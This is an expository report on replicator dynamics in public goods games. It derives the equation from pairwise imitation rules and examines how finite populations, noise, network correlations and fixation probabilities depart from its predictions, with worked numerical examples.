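# Replicator Dynamics for Public Goods Games: Its Assumptions and What Finite, Asynchronous Simulations Show

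## The public goods game and the replicator equation

A public goods game is a model of joint effort in which group members independently choose whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and every member receives an equal share, whether or not they contributed. Economists and psychologists run the game in the laboratory with real money, and biologists use it to model collective hunting, shelter and defence. Evolutionary game theorists study how behaviours spread through a population according to their payoffs. They usually analyse the game with the replicator equation, a differential equation for the share of the population that follows each strategy. For the basic game, the equation has a short solution in which contributors die out.

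### Payoffs within one group

Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, describe a typical laboratory version. Six strangers who will not meet again receive ten dollars each and may put some of it into a pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among the six. If everyone contributes the full ten dollars, everyone leaves with thirty. But each dollar a player contributes brings that player only fifty cents back, so a player earns more by contributing less, whatever the others do. In experiments many people contribute anyway, but contributions shrink over repeated rounds and eventually stop.

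The theoretical game reduces the choice to all or nothing. A group has $N$ members. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ into the pool and a defector pays nothing. The pool grows by the multiplier $r$. In a group with $k$ cooperators the payoffs are

$$P_D(k)=\frac{rkc}{N}\ \text{ for a defector},\qquad P_C(k)=\frac{rkc}{N}-c\ \text{ for a cooperator}.$$

Each member earns $(r-1)c$ if all $N$ cooperate and zero if all defect, so when $r > 1$ everyone does better under full cooperation than under full defection.

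Now take a single player who has $j$ cooperators among the $N-1$ co-players. Defecting earns $rjc/N$. Cooperating adds one more contribution to the pool and earns $r(j+1)c/N-c$. The difference is

$$P_C(j+1)-P_D(j)=-c\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right),$$

and $j$ has dropped out of it. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) treats $c(1-r/N)$ as the net cost of contributing: the player pays $c$ and gets $rc/N$ of it back. As long as $r$ is smaller than $N$ this cost is positive, and defecting is the better choice against any behaviour of the co-players. With $r$ between 1 and $N$, then, each player gains by defecting and the group loses by it, which is what game theorists mean by a social dilemma.

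The net cost $c(1-r/N)$ differs from the payoff gap inside a mixed group, where a defector earns the full $c$ more than a cooperator because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed. This gap is the same for every $r$. As Hauert (2005) points out in *Public goods games*, when $r$ is larger than $N$, the defectors in a mixed group still earn more than the cooperators beside them, yet each defector would earn more by switching to cooperation. Selfish players then contribute, and the benefit to everyone else is a by-product. Evolution in a large population depends on the net cost, because a strategy spreads or shrinks according to its average payoff over many different groups, and a cooperator's own contribution is part of every pool that the cooperator shares in.

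### When contributors get nothing back

In the "others-only" variant of the game, each multiplied contribution is divided equally among the other $N-1$ members, so the contributor gets none of it back. With $j$ cooperators among the co-players, a defector earns $rjc/(N-1)$ and a cooperator earns $c$ less, whatever the values of $r$ and $N$. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) uses this form, as does *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2025), which writes $b$ for the benefit $rc$.

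De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, explain the reason for using the others-only game. In the ordinary game the dilemma disappears when a group has fewer than $r$ members, so a model in which groups sometimes shrink can produce cooperation for that reason alone. In the others-only game the dilemma always remains. De Silva and colleagues trace the idea to experiments that Yamagishi published in 1986. He wanted to learn about very large groups, where people get back practically nothing from their own contributions, but he could only bring small groups into the laboratory, so he removed that return entirely.

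For a fixed group size, the ordinary and others-only versions are the same game with different parameters, as *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) notes in passing. In an ordinary game with $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=1$, each contribution gives each of the four co-players 0.6 and costs the contributor 0.4 net. An others-only game with a cost of 0.4 and a multiplier of 6 has the same effects, since $6\times0.4/4=0.6$. In general, the matching others-only game has cost $c(1-r/N)$ and multiplier $r(N-1)/(N-r)$. Both expressions depend on $N$, so the equivalence fails when the group size varies, for instance when some players, called loners, may stay out of the game.

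### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several strategies. Write $x_i$ for the share of individuals who use strategy $i$, $F_i$ for the expected payoff of that strategy in the present population, and $\bar F=\sum_i x_iF_i$ for the population average. The replicator equation is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(F_i-\bar F).$$

The share of a strategy grows, in proportion to its present size, at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the average.

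Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced the equation to game theory to describe how a population moves when it is away from equilibrium. If the number of individuals using strategy $i$ grows at the rate $F_i$ per head, the whole population grows at the average rate $\bar F$. The share $x_i$ is the number of $i$-users divided by the total, so its growth rate is the difference, $F_i-\bar F$. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, the same differential equation had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks, and it received its present name only in 1983.

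Taylor and Jonker already mentioned two mechanisms that could produce the replicator equation. In the reproductive interpretation, payoff is the number of offspring, and offspring use their parents' strategy. In the social interpretation, people in a fixed population switch to strategies that are doing well, and payoff can be money or anything else they care about. The social interpretation needs a separate justification because a person's wish to do better is not a growth rate. The justification is that certain rules for copying more successful individuals lead to the replicator equation when the population is very large. Papers on public goods often mix the vocabulary of the two interpretations. For instance, De Silva and colleagues use the terms "selection" and "mutation" but add that these imply no genetic transmission.

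With only cooperators (share $x$) and defectors (share $y=1-x$), the average payoff is $xF_C+(1-x)F_D$, and the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,(F_C-F_D).$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ makes change slow when either strategy is rare. At $x=0$ and $x=1$ change stops entirely, because no one can inherit or copy a strategy that no one plays.

### Averaging over random groups

To use the equation one needs the expected payoffs $F_C$ and $F_D$, and these depend on who meets whom. The usual assumption is a well-mixed population, in which every individual is equally likely to be in a group with any other, or to imitate any other. If the population is also infinitely large, each of a player's $N-1$ co-players is a cooperator with probability $x$, independently of the rest. The chance of having exactly $j$ cooperating co-players is then binomial:

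$$\binom{N-1}{j}x^j(1-x)^{N-1-j}.$$

A strategy's expected payoff is its payoff for each $j$, weighted by these chances and added up. It is an average over all the groups a player could land in, as opposed to the realised payoff, which is what the player earned in the groups actually joined. Since the payoffs are linear in $j$, and the mean of $j$ is $(N-1)x$, the sums collapse to

$$F_D=\frac{rc(N-1)}{N}\,x,\qquad F_C=F_D-c\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right).$$

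Cooperators and defectors face the same distribution of co-players, so their expected payoffs differ by exactly the net cost of contributing. Inserting this difference gives the replicator equation for the public goods game:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x(1-x)\,c\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right).$$

In the others-only variant the net cost is $c$ itself and the equation becomes $dx/dt=-x(1-x)c$, without $r$ or $N$.

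An example with $N=5$, $r=3$, $c=1$ and a population split evenly between the two strategies shows what the averaging does.

| Cooperators among the four co-players | Probability | Defector's payoff | Cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The expected payoffs are 1.2 for a defector and 0.8 for a cooperator, with a population average of 1.0. In every row, the defector earns 0.4 more than the cooperator. But when a cooperator and a defector from different groups have each played one game, the cooperator has earned more about 36% of the time, because it happened to have more cooperators among its co-players. The replicator equation uses only the expected payoffs and leaves out this variation.

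Because the payoffs are linear, the group matters little in this simplest case, though the averaging hides this. Hauert shows that one public goods game among $N$ players gives the same payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma between every pair of them, where a cooperator pays a cost to give the partner a benefit. With the numbers above, each pairwise game has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1.

### How fast the cooperators disappear

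Write $s=c(1-r/N)$ for the net cost. Dividing the equation by $x(1-x)$ shows that the ratio of cooperators to defectors, $x/(1-x)$, shrinks at the constant rate $s$. From a starting share $x_0$ the solution is

$$x(t)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\,e^{st}}.$$

In the example $s=1-3/5=0.4$, and from $x_0=0.5$ the share of cooperators is $1/(1+e^{0.4t})$. It falls to 12% at $t=5$ and to about 2% at $t=10$. The average payoff in the population, $(r-1)cx$, falls from 1 to about 0.04 over the same period. If the population starts with 99% cooperators, their share takes about 11.5 units of time to fall to 50% and then follows the same curve. Raising the multiplier slows the decline, but the share still goes to zero as long as $r$ is below 5. At $r=4.5$ cooperators still make up 27% of the population at $t=10$. Their share grows only when $r$ exceeds 5.

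These times are measured in units set by the payoffs, not in generations or rounds of play. Doubling every payoff doubles the speed. Authors commonly rescale time to absorb any constant factor. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026), which still uses the standard equations, does this.

The uniform slide towards defection also depends on a constant multiplier $r$. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, let the multiplier change with the number of contributors, which they think is far closer to real public goods. With groups of eight and a multiplier that rises from 3 for a lone contributor to 7 for a full group, their formulas predict that cooperation vanishes if it starts below 62.5% of the population and takes over if it starts above, even though the multiplier never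 reaches the group size. When returns diminish steeply enough, cooperators and defectors coexist. These results come from changing the game, while the assumptions of the replicator equation stay the same.

### The premises

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, list four hypotheses behind the replicator equation: an infinitely large population, random meetings that let each strategy earn its average payoff, no mutation, and growth that is linear in the payoff difference. They regard the absence of mutation as harmless, since one can add it and obtain the replicator-mutator equation, which *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) applies to this very game. Linearity depends on how individuals copy one another. The remaining hypotheses, spelled out for groups, come to the following:

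1. The population is infinite. Only then can a share change smoothly. In a population of $M$ individuals it moves in steps of $1/M$, and chance affects every step.
2. Groups form at random and have a known size $N$. The binomial formula needs both, and the sign of $1-r/N$ depends on the size.
3. Expected payoffs drive the change. Players copy, or reproduce, as if each strategy had earned its average over all possible groups.
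4. All payoffs belong to the same moment. The equation computes the change at time $t$ from the payoffs that the population state at time $t$ would yield, which presupposes that play is fast and that strategies change slowly.

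## How the equation follows from individuals copying one another

The replicator equation describes only population shares, but under its social interpretation it should match the behavior of a large population whose members occasionally copy one another. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary and admittedly non-rigorous derivation for players who know only their own payoff from a single game and the payoff of one other player. Working through the derivation for the public goods game shows at which step each of the four premises is needed.

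### One act of copying

Take a population of $M$ players, $i$ of them cooperators, so that $x=i/M$. The process repeats the following step:

1. Every player draws $N-1$ co-players at random from the rest of the population and plays one public goods game with them. The result is that player's realised payoff.
2. Two players come up at random, a focal player and a model.
3. If the model earned more, the focal player copies the model's strategy with probability (model's payoff − focal player's payoff)$/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between a cooperator's and a defector's payoff. If the model earned the same or less, nothing changes.
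4. The clock advances by $1/M$, so each player is the focal player once per unit of time on average.

Since every player has a separate group, the two payoffs in step 3 hardly ever come from the same game.

In the example with $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=1$, the largest payoff difference is $\Delta=2.8$, between a defector with four cooperating co-players, who earns 2.4, and a cooperator with none, who earns −0.4. In general, $\Delta=c\,(1+r(N-2)/N)$ as long as $r$ is below $N$. A defector who earned 0.6 and compares itself with a cooperator who earned 2.0 switches with probability $1.4/2.8=0.5$. If the cooperator is instead the one comparing payoffs, it keeps cooperating.

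### From M players to a differential equation

The number of cooperators changes only when the focal player and the model use different strategies. The chance that the focal player is a defector and the model a cooperator is $\frac{M-i}{M}\cdot\frac{i}{M-1}$, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Let $p_\alpha$ be the fraction of cooperators who earned $\alpha$ and $q_\beta$ the fraction of defectors who earned $\beta$. Write $[u]_+$ for $u$ when $u$ is positive and for zero otherwise. Then the probabilities that the step adds a cooperator ($T^+$) or removes one ($T^-$) are

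$$T^+=\frac{i(M-i)}{M(M-1)}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}p_\alpha q_\beta\frac{[\alpha-\beta]_+}{\Delta},\qquad T^-=\frac{i(M-i)}{M(M-1)}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}p_\alpha q_\beta\frac{[\beta-\alpha]_+}{\Delta}.$$

Each formula has a kink in it, because players copy only those who did better. The kinks disappear on subtraction, since $[u]_+-[-u]_+=u$ for every number $u$:

$$T^+-T^-=\frac{i(M-i)}{M(M-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\Delta}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}p_\alpha q_\beta(\alpha-\beta)=\frac{i(M-i)}{M(M-1)}\cdot\frac{\hat F_C-\hat F_D}{\Delta}.$$

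Here $\hat F_C$ and $\hat F_D$ are the average payoffs that the cooperators and the defectors actually earned. The calculation so far is exact for any population size. A step moves the share $x$ by $1/M$ and lasts $1/M$ of a time unit, so $T^+-T^-$ is also the expected change of $x$ per unit of time.

Now let $M$ grow. The fraction in front tends to $x(1-x)$. By the law of large numbers, the average that thousands of cooperators earned in thousands of random groups approaches the expected payoff $F_C$, and likewise for the defectors. What remains is

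$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1}{\Delta}\,x(1-x)(F_C-F_D)=-\frac{c\,(1-r/N)}{\Delta}\,x(1-x),$$

the replicator equation with a slower clock. In the example the cooperators' share still falls from 50% to 12%, but after 14 units of time where the unscaled equation needs 5.

The derivation uses the infinite population when it applies the law of large numbers. That step requires many cooperators and many defectors, so a few surviving cooperators can earn an average far from $F_C$ however large the whole population is. The binomial formula for $F_C$ and $F_D$ assumes random groups of known size. Step 1 assumes that all payoffs belong to the same moment, since everyone plays again before each act of copying. Players never use expected payoffs, which appear only because summing over all possible meetings turns many noisy comparisons into a difference of two averages.

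The equation describes only the net change in the number of cooperators. For example, in a population of 1,000, half of them cooperators, about 16 defectors become cooperators and about 52 cooperators become defectors during one unit of time. The equation gives only the net loss of about 36 cooperators.

### Why the copying rule must be linear

That cancellation depends on the form of the rule. Suppose a focal player copies a model who earned $u$ more with some probability $\varphi(u)$, where $u$ may be negative. Defectors copying cooperators and cooperators copying defectors pull in opposite directions, and the net pull from a meeting between a cooperator who earned $\alpha$ and a defector who earned $\beta$ is $g(\alpha-\beta)$, with $g(u)=\varphi(u)-\varphi(-u)$. In a large population

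$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\sum_{\alpha,\beta}p_\alpha q_\beta\,g(\alpha-\beta).$$

The sum reduces to a multiple of $F_C-F_D$ for every payoff distribution only if $g$ is a straight line through zero. If $g$ is curved, its average over many meetings differs from its value at the average payoff difference, so the sum also depends on the shape of the payoff distribution.

The condition applies to the net pull $g$ and leaves the rule itself some freedom. Fontanari's rule has a kink and never copies a worse-off model. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, used a rule without a kink,

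$$\varphi(u)=\frac12+\frac{w}{2}\,\frac{u}{\Delta},$$

where the selection strength $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Players under this rule flip a coin that payoffs bias slightly, and they sometimes copy someone who did worse. The net pull is $wu/\Delta$, so at $w=1$ both rules lead to the same equation. A player need not even compare two payoffs. The textbook chapter *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* lists six agent-based models behind the replicator equation, made of three rules that players apply either to expected payoffs or to the payoff of one game. In one of the rules the chance of copying rises linearly with the model's payoff and ignores the player's own. In another it falls linearly with the player's own payoff and ignores the model's. Subtracting the two directions gives a multiple of $\alpha-\beta$ in each case.

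Sensible players might also have a reason to choose proportional copying. Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considered agents in a finite population who are randomly matched, receive a payoff and then observe one other agent. He found that the best of the rules that raise expected payoffs however the matching works out is to copy agents who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

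Two popular alternatives don't meet the condition. In one, players copy anyone who earned more, however small the difference. The other is the Fermi rule, $\varphi(u)=1/(1+e^{-wu})$ with $w>0$, which has net pull $\tanh(wu/2)$. The table gives the pull against cooperators (their rate of decline divided by $x(1-x)$) when players compare single-game payoffs in the example with $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=1$.

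| Rule | Cooperators near 0% or 100% | Cooperators at 10% or 90% | Cooperators at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fermi rule, $w=10$ | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Copy whoever earned more | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Only proportional copying has the constant pull that the replicator equation requires. When nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects, almost all groups look alike, so the defector earns 0.4 more in nearly every comparison. In an evenly divided population, chance differences between groups often outweigh that advantage. Copying whoever earned more also doesn't depend on how much more they earned. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 4.5 cuts the pull under proportional copying to about 0.03 but doesn't change the last row of the table.

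In the basic game, these rules still agree on the direction. A random cooperator and a random defector draw their co-players from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to get the better group, and the net cost of contributing makes the cooperator more likely to earn less. Any rule under which net switching toward the higher earner increases with the payoff difference therefore drives cooperators out when $r$ is below $N$. The rules need not agree in other games. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) studies the rule of copying whoever realised more. It finds that, in general, a strategy with a higher expected payoff need not grow faster and that a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no one gains by switching, need not be a resting point. Strategies that do strictly worse against every opponent still disappear under this rule.

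Matters are simpler when players somehow know expected payoffs. Then every comparison between a cooperator and a defector gives the same difference, and no averaging over a curve takes place. Hauert and McAvoy obtain for the Fermi rule

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\tanh\!\left(\frac{w}{2}(F_C-F_D)\right).$$

In the basic game $F_C-F_D$ is the constant $-c(1-r/N)$, so this is the replicator equation at a different speed. When the difference varies with $x$, for example when the multiplier depends on the number of contributors, the two equations have the same resting points but their solutions approach them at different rates. The equations coincide only for weak selection. The section on what players must know about payoffs covers how many games a player must play before realised payoffs behave like expected ones.

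### Drift and noise

Traulsen and colleagues gave a more general route, which works for any process in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. Such a process is fully specified by the two probabilities $T^+$ and $T^-$ at each value of $x$. In one step, $x$ rises by $1/M$ with probability $T^+$ and falls by $1/M$ with probability $T^-$. The mean change is $(T^+-T^-)/M$ and the variance is close to $(T^++T^-)/M^2$. Over the $M$ steps of one time unit, the means add up to $T^+-T^-$ and the variances to $(T^++T^-)/M$. For large $M$ the share of cooperators therefore follows

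$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\underbrace{T^+(x)-T^-(x)}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{T^+(x)+T^-(x)}{M}}}_{\text{size of the noise}}\;\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is random noise without memory. The formal version starts from the master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible number of cooperators, and expands it in powers of $1/M$. Terms of order $1/M$ give the drift and terms of order $1/M^2$ give the noise.

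Physicists call $T^+-T^-$ the drift, but biologists call it selection. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) warn in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that "genetic drift" in biology means the random part. This report uses "drift" in the physicists' sense and calls the random part demographic noise.

The noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, while the drift does not depend on $M$. In the running example, with the coin-flipping rule at $w=1$ and half the population cooperating, the drift is −0.036 per unit of time. The typical random change over one unit of time is 0.05 in a population of 100, 0.016 in a population of 1,000 and 0.005 in a population of 10,000. With 100 players, chance therefore outweighs selection over one unit of time. Over longer periods selection catches up, because its effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of the noise grows only with the square root of time.

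Rules that produce the same drift, and therefore the same replicator equation, can produce different noise. The coin-flipping rule has $T^++T^-=x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 at $x=1/2$, because players with different strategies copy one another half the time even when payoffs hardly differ. Fontanari's rule gives 0.068 there, so the random changes are about half as large. In an extreme case that Fontanari mentions, a majority-vote game among $N$ players, all players have the same expected payoff but not the same realised payoff. Players who copy only those with a higher expected payoff would never change strategy. If they compare realised payoffs instead, the strategy shares wander at random.

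At $x=0$ and $x=1$ both drift and noise vanish, because everyone behaves the same way and copying changes nothing. The noise must therefore depend on $x$. Some models instead add noise of constant size to the replicator equation, which can push the share below zero or above one, so modellers need a separate rule to prevent this.

Simulations follow the approximation closely. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with benefit 1 and cost 0.5, starting from 10% defectors, and averaged over a million runs. As the population size $M$ grew, both the variance and the gap between the average course and the replicator equation shrank in proportion to $1/M$. In a game with one dominant strategy, Traulsen and Hauert started that strategy at a 20% share. With 100 players, the possible outcomes spread widely after a few units of time, but with 10,000 they stayed in a narrow band around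 the deterministic course. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends the method to any number of strategies and to mutation.

These limits keep the selection strength $w$ fixed as $M$ increases. If $w$ instead falls in proportion to $1/M$, the drift and the variance of the noise shrink together, and chance still matters at every population size. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) sets out scaling assumptions under which the replicator equation is the formal limit of the Moran process, a standard model of births and deaths. It concludes that the relationship "is not as strong as one might expect". The next section covers how long the equation remains a good guide in a population of a given size.

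### Births in proportion to payoff

The Moran process comes from population genetics and suits the reproductive interpretation. At each step, one individual reproduces, and its single offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, so that $M$ stays constant. The chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, which combines a baseline of 1 with the payoff from the game:

$$f=1-w+w\times\text{payoff}.$$

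Traulsen and Hauert compare the choice to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger fields. At $w=0$ all fields are equal. Fitness cannot be negative, which limits $w$ when payoffs can be negative. In the running example, a lone cooperator earns −0.4, so $w$ must stay below about 0.71.

A cooperator gains ground when a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, so for a large population

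$$T^+=\frac{x f_C}{\bar f}\,(1-x),\qquad T^-=\frac{(1-x)f_D}{\bar f}\,x,$$

where $\bar f=xf_C+(1-x)f_D$ is the average fitness. The division by $\bar f$ is there because the fields must fill the whole wheel. Subtracting gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,\frac{w\,(F_C-F_D)}{1-w+w\bar F}.$$

This is the adjusted replicator equation. It has the same resting points as the standard one and the same direction of change everywhere, but its speed depends on the population's average payoff, because a payoff advantage of 0.4 is a larger relative difference when that average is low.

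In the public goods game the average payoff is $(r-1)cx$, so the adjusted equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x(1-x)\,\frac{w\,c\,(1-r/N)}{1-w+w(r-1)cx}.$$

With $w=0.5$ in the running example, the pull against cooperators is 0.13 when nearly everyone cooperates and 0.40 when nearly everyone defects. So free-riding spreads slowly while the population is prosperous and faster as it grows poorer. Under the standard equation, cooperators take exactly as long to fall from 99% to 50% of the population as from 50% to 1%. Under the adjusted equation, the first fall takes about 31 units of time and the second about 15.

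That pattern also depends on the formula for fitness. Hauert and McAvoy use the exponential $f=e^{w\times\text{payoff}}$, which is always positive. In the basic game, the part of the payoff that everyone shares then cancels from the ratio of fitnesses. At the same $w$, the pull is 0.22 when cooperators are common and 0.18 when they are rare, so the decline now slows slightly as cooperators become rarer.

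For two strategies in a single population, the standard and adjusted equations differ only in how fast the population moves along the same path. With two interacting populations, a change of speed no longer accounts for the difference. Traulsen and colleagues demonstrate this with Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", a game in which the best strategy for males depends on what females do and vice versa. In an infinite population, the standard equation produces endless cycles, while the adjusted equation spirals into a stable mixture. The biologist John Maynard Smith had asked which equation describes evolution better. Traulsen and colleagues answer that it depends entirely on how individuals replace or copy one another. They also note that the Moran process requires perfect information about the whole population to set each individual's chance of reproducing, whereas in pairwise copying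 a player needs to know only two payoffs.

### The mean-field approximation

Both equations are mean-field approximations, which replace the individuals someone meets with the population average. Roca and colleagues describe the alternative, in the language of physics, as including fluctuations and correlations. Dropping the noise term removes the fluctuations. The derivation had already removed the correlations, less visibly, by setting the chance of pairing a defector with a cooperator to $x(1-x)$ and by drawing the co-players of cooperators and defectors from the same binomial distribution.

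The average payoff over all possible groups does not always equal the payoff in a group of average composition. The two are equal in the basic game, where payoffs are linear, but not in Hauert and McAvoy's game with groups of eight and a multiplier that rises from 3 to 7. When $c=1$ and half the population cooperates, a defector expects 2.06 on average over random groups but would get 1.94 in a group of average composition.

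When people copy those near them, neighbours become alike, so their strategies are correlated. Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation*, calculated the effect for a prisoner's dilemma on a random network where everyone has $k$ neighbours and payoffs influence copying only weakly. The proportion of mixed pairs, in which one neighbour cooperates and the other defects, settles at $(k-2)/(k-1)$ of its value under random mixing. Strategies can change only in mixed pairs, so with four neighbours cooperators disappear at two thirds of the speed that the mean-field equation predicts. Simulations with 100,000 players agree with the corrected formula. In other models the error goes beyond speed. For games whose payoffs depend on a changing environment, *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) reports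 that mean-field equations predict large oscillations on several networks where agent-based simulations behave quite differently.

In the public goods game, correlations between neighbours' strategies can move the threshold at which cooperation survives. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2024), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, placed players on a random network with four neighbours each. A player's group consists of the player and the four neighbours, so $N=5$, and players copy neighbours by the Fermi rule. The master equations track cooperators and defectors separately for each number of cooperating neighbours, so they account for the tendency of cooperators to sit next to cooperators. When players always copy a better-off neighbour and never a worse-off one, cooperators survive above $r=2.5$, both in the equations and in simulations with 100,000 players. With random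 groups drawn afresh, the threshold would be $r=5$. A defector with $m$ cooperating neighbours earns $rm/5$, and a cooperator with $m'$ earns $r(m'+1)/5-1$. For $r$ between 2.5 and 5, a cooperator therefore earns more than a defector if it has just one more cooperating neighbour, whereas slightly below 2.5 it needs two more. Under random mixing, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have the extra cooperating neighbours, but on the network cooperators regularly have them because they cluster. As copying becomes noisier, the threshold rises back towards 5, and in the limit of very noisy copying it equals the replicator equation's threshold, $r=N$.

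## What an infinite population leaves out

The replicator equation predicts that cooperators die out from any starting share below 100% whenever $r$ is below $N$. A population with $M$ members can depart from this prediction for two reasons. First, co-players come from the other $M-1$ members, so a cooperator meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does. Second, players change strategy one at a time and partly by chance, so the strategy that earns less sometimes takes over. With two strategies and constant returns, both effects have exact formulas.

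### Drawing co-players without replacement

Suppose $i$ of the $M$ players cooperate. A defector draws its $N-1$ co-players from the $M-1$ other players, of whom $i$ cooperate, so it has $(N-1)\,i/(M-1)$ cooperating co-players on average. A cooperator has $(N-1)(i-1)/(M-1)$ on average, because it cannot be its own co-player and only $i-1$ of the others cooperate. The binomial formula omits this difference of $(N-1)/(M-1)$.

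Each cooperating co-player is worth $rc/N$, so the cooperator loses $\frac{rc}{N}\cdot\frac{N-1}{M-1}$ on top of the net cost $c(1-r/N)$. Adding the two gives

$$F_C-F_D=-s_M,\qquad s_M=c\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\cdot\frac{M-N}{M-1}\right).$$

Cooperators earn more than defectors on average only if

$$r>\frac{N(M-1)}{M-N}.$$

For groups of five, cooperators earn more than defectors only if the multiplier exceeds 9 in a population of 10, about 6.3 in a population of 20 and about 5.2 in a population of 100. The threshold falls to 5 only in the limit of an infinite population. With $r=3$ and $c=1$, the disadvantage of cooperating is 0.424 in a population of 100, compared with 0.4 in the replicator equation.

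In a population of 10 with $r=6$, a defector who switched to cooperation would gain, since each contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor. Defectors still spread, because they earn a third of a unit more than cooperators on average. Every contribution also enriches the contributor's rivals, and in a small population the same few rivals benefit repeatedly. Hauert and McAvoy describe the extreme case, in which one group contains the whole population. Every cooperator then earns exactly $c$ less than every defector, so no finite $r$ is high enough for cooperation to spread, and it declines even when contributing would make the contributor better off. They call withholding a contribution under these conditions spite, because the defector gives up some of its own income to reduce everyone else's by more.

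When $r$ exceeds the threshold, cooperators win even though a defector out-earns every cooperator in its own group. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a strategy that does worse within every mixed group does better on average over all groups. Cooperators are in cooperative groups more often because a cooperator's group always contains at least one cooperator, itself. The paradox cannot arise when the whole population forms a single group, because there are no other groups to average over.

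The others-only game has no such threshold, and a finite population raises the disadvantage of cooperating from $c$ to $c\,(1+r/(M-1))$. Traulsen and Hauert give the same correction for the prisoner's dilemma, with a benefit $b$ in place of $rc$.

In a well-mixed population, the correction stays the same under another way of forming groups that Hauert and McAvoy checked, in which every player hosts one game and invites $N-1$ others at random. Each player then plays $N$ games on average, one as host and the rest as a guest. This makes the expected payoffs $N$ times as large but changes nothing else.

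### The probability of taking over

In a population without mutation, players copy only strategies that someone is using, so a strategy that disappears cannot return. Fixation, the takeover of the whole population by one strategy, is therefore certain eventually, but which strategy takes over is uncertain. Let $\phi_i$ be the probability that cooperation reaches fixation when $i$ players cooperate now, so that $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_M=1$.

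In one step the number of cooperators rises by one with probability $T_i^+$, falls by one with probability $T_i^-$, or stays put. The fixation probability today must equal its average over these possibilities:

$$\phi_i=T_i^+\phi_{i+1}+T_i^-\phi_{i-1}+(1-T_i^+-T_i^-)\,\phi_i.$$

Rearranging shows that each increment is a multiple of the one before it,

$$\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i=\gamma_i\,(\phi_i-\phi_{i-1}),\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{T_i^-}{T_i^+}.$$

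All the increments together must add up to 1, because $\phi$ climbs from 0 to 1. That fixes the size of the first increment. Write $\Gamma_k=\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_k$ for the product of the first $k$ ratios, with $\Gamma_0=1$. Then

$$\phi_i=\frac{\Gamma_0+\Gamma_1+\dots+\Gamma_{i-1}}{\Gamma_0+\Gamma_1+\dots+\Gamma_{M-1}}.$$

The formula holds for any process that changes the number of cooperators by at most one per step. Under the Fermi rule, where the probability of copying is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference, it becomes much simpler. If players compare expected payoffs, the ratio $\gamma_i$ equals $e^{-w(F_C-F_D)}=e^{ws_M}$. In the basic game this is the same number for every $i$, so both sums are geometric series and

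$$\phi_i=\frac{e^{ws_Mi}-1}{e^{ws_MM}-1}.$$

As $w$ approaches 0, this tends to $i/M$, because without selection each player is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody ends up with.

For $M=100$, $N=5$, $r=3$, $c=1$ and an initial even split of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{50ws_M})$. Cooperators take over with probability 0.45 at $w=0.01$, 0.11 at $w=0.1$, and less than one in a billion at $w=1$. The replicator equation predicts that cooperators go extinct at all three values, with $w$ affecting only the speed. The table repeats the calculation for other population sizes, each starting from an even split.

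| Population size $M$ | $w=0.01$ | $w=0.1$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.11 | $6\times10^{-10}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | $4\times10^{-88}$ |

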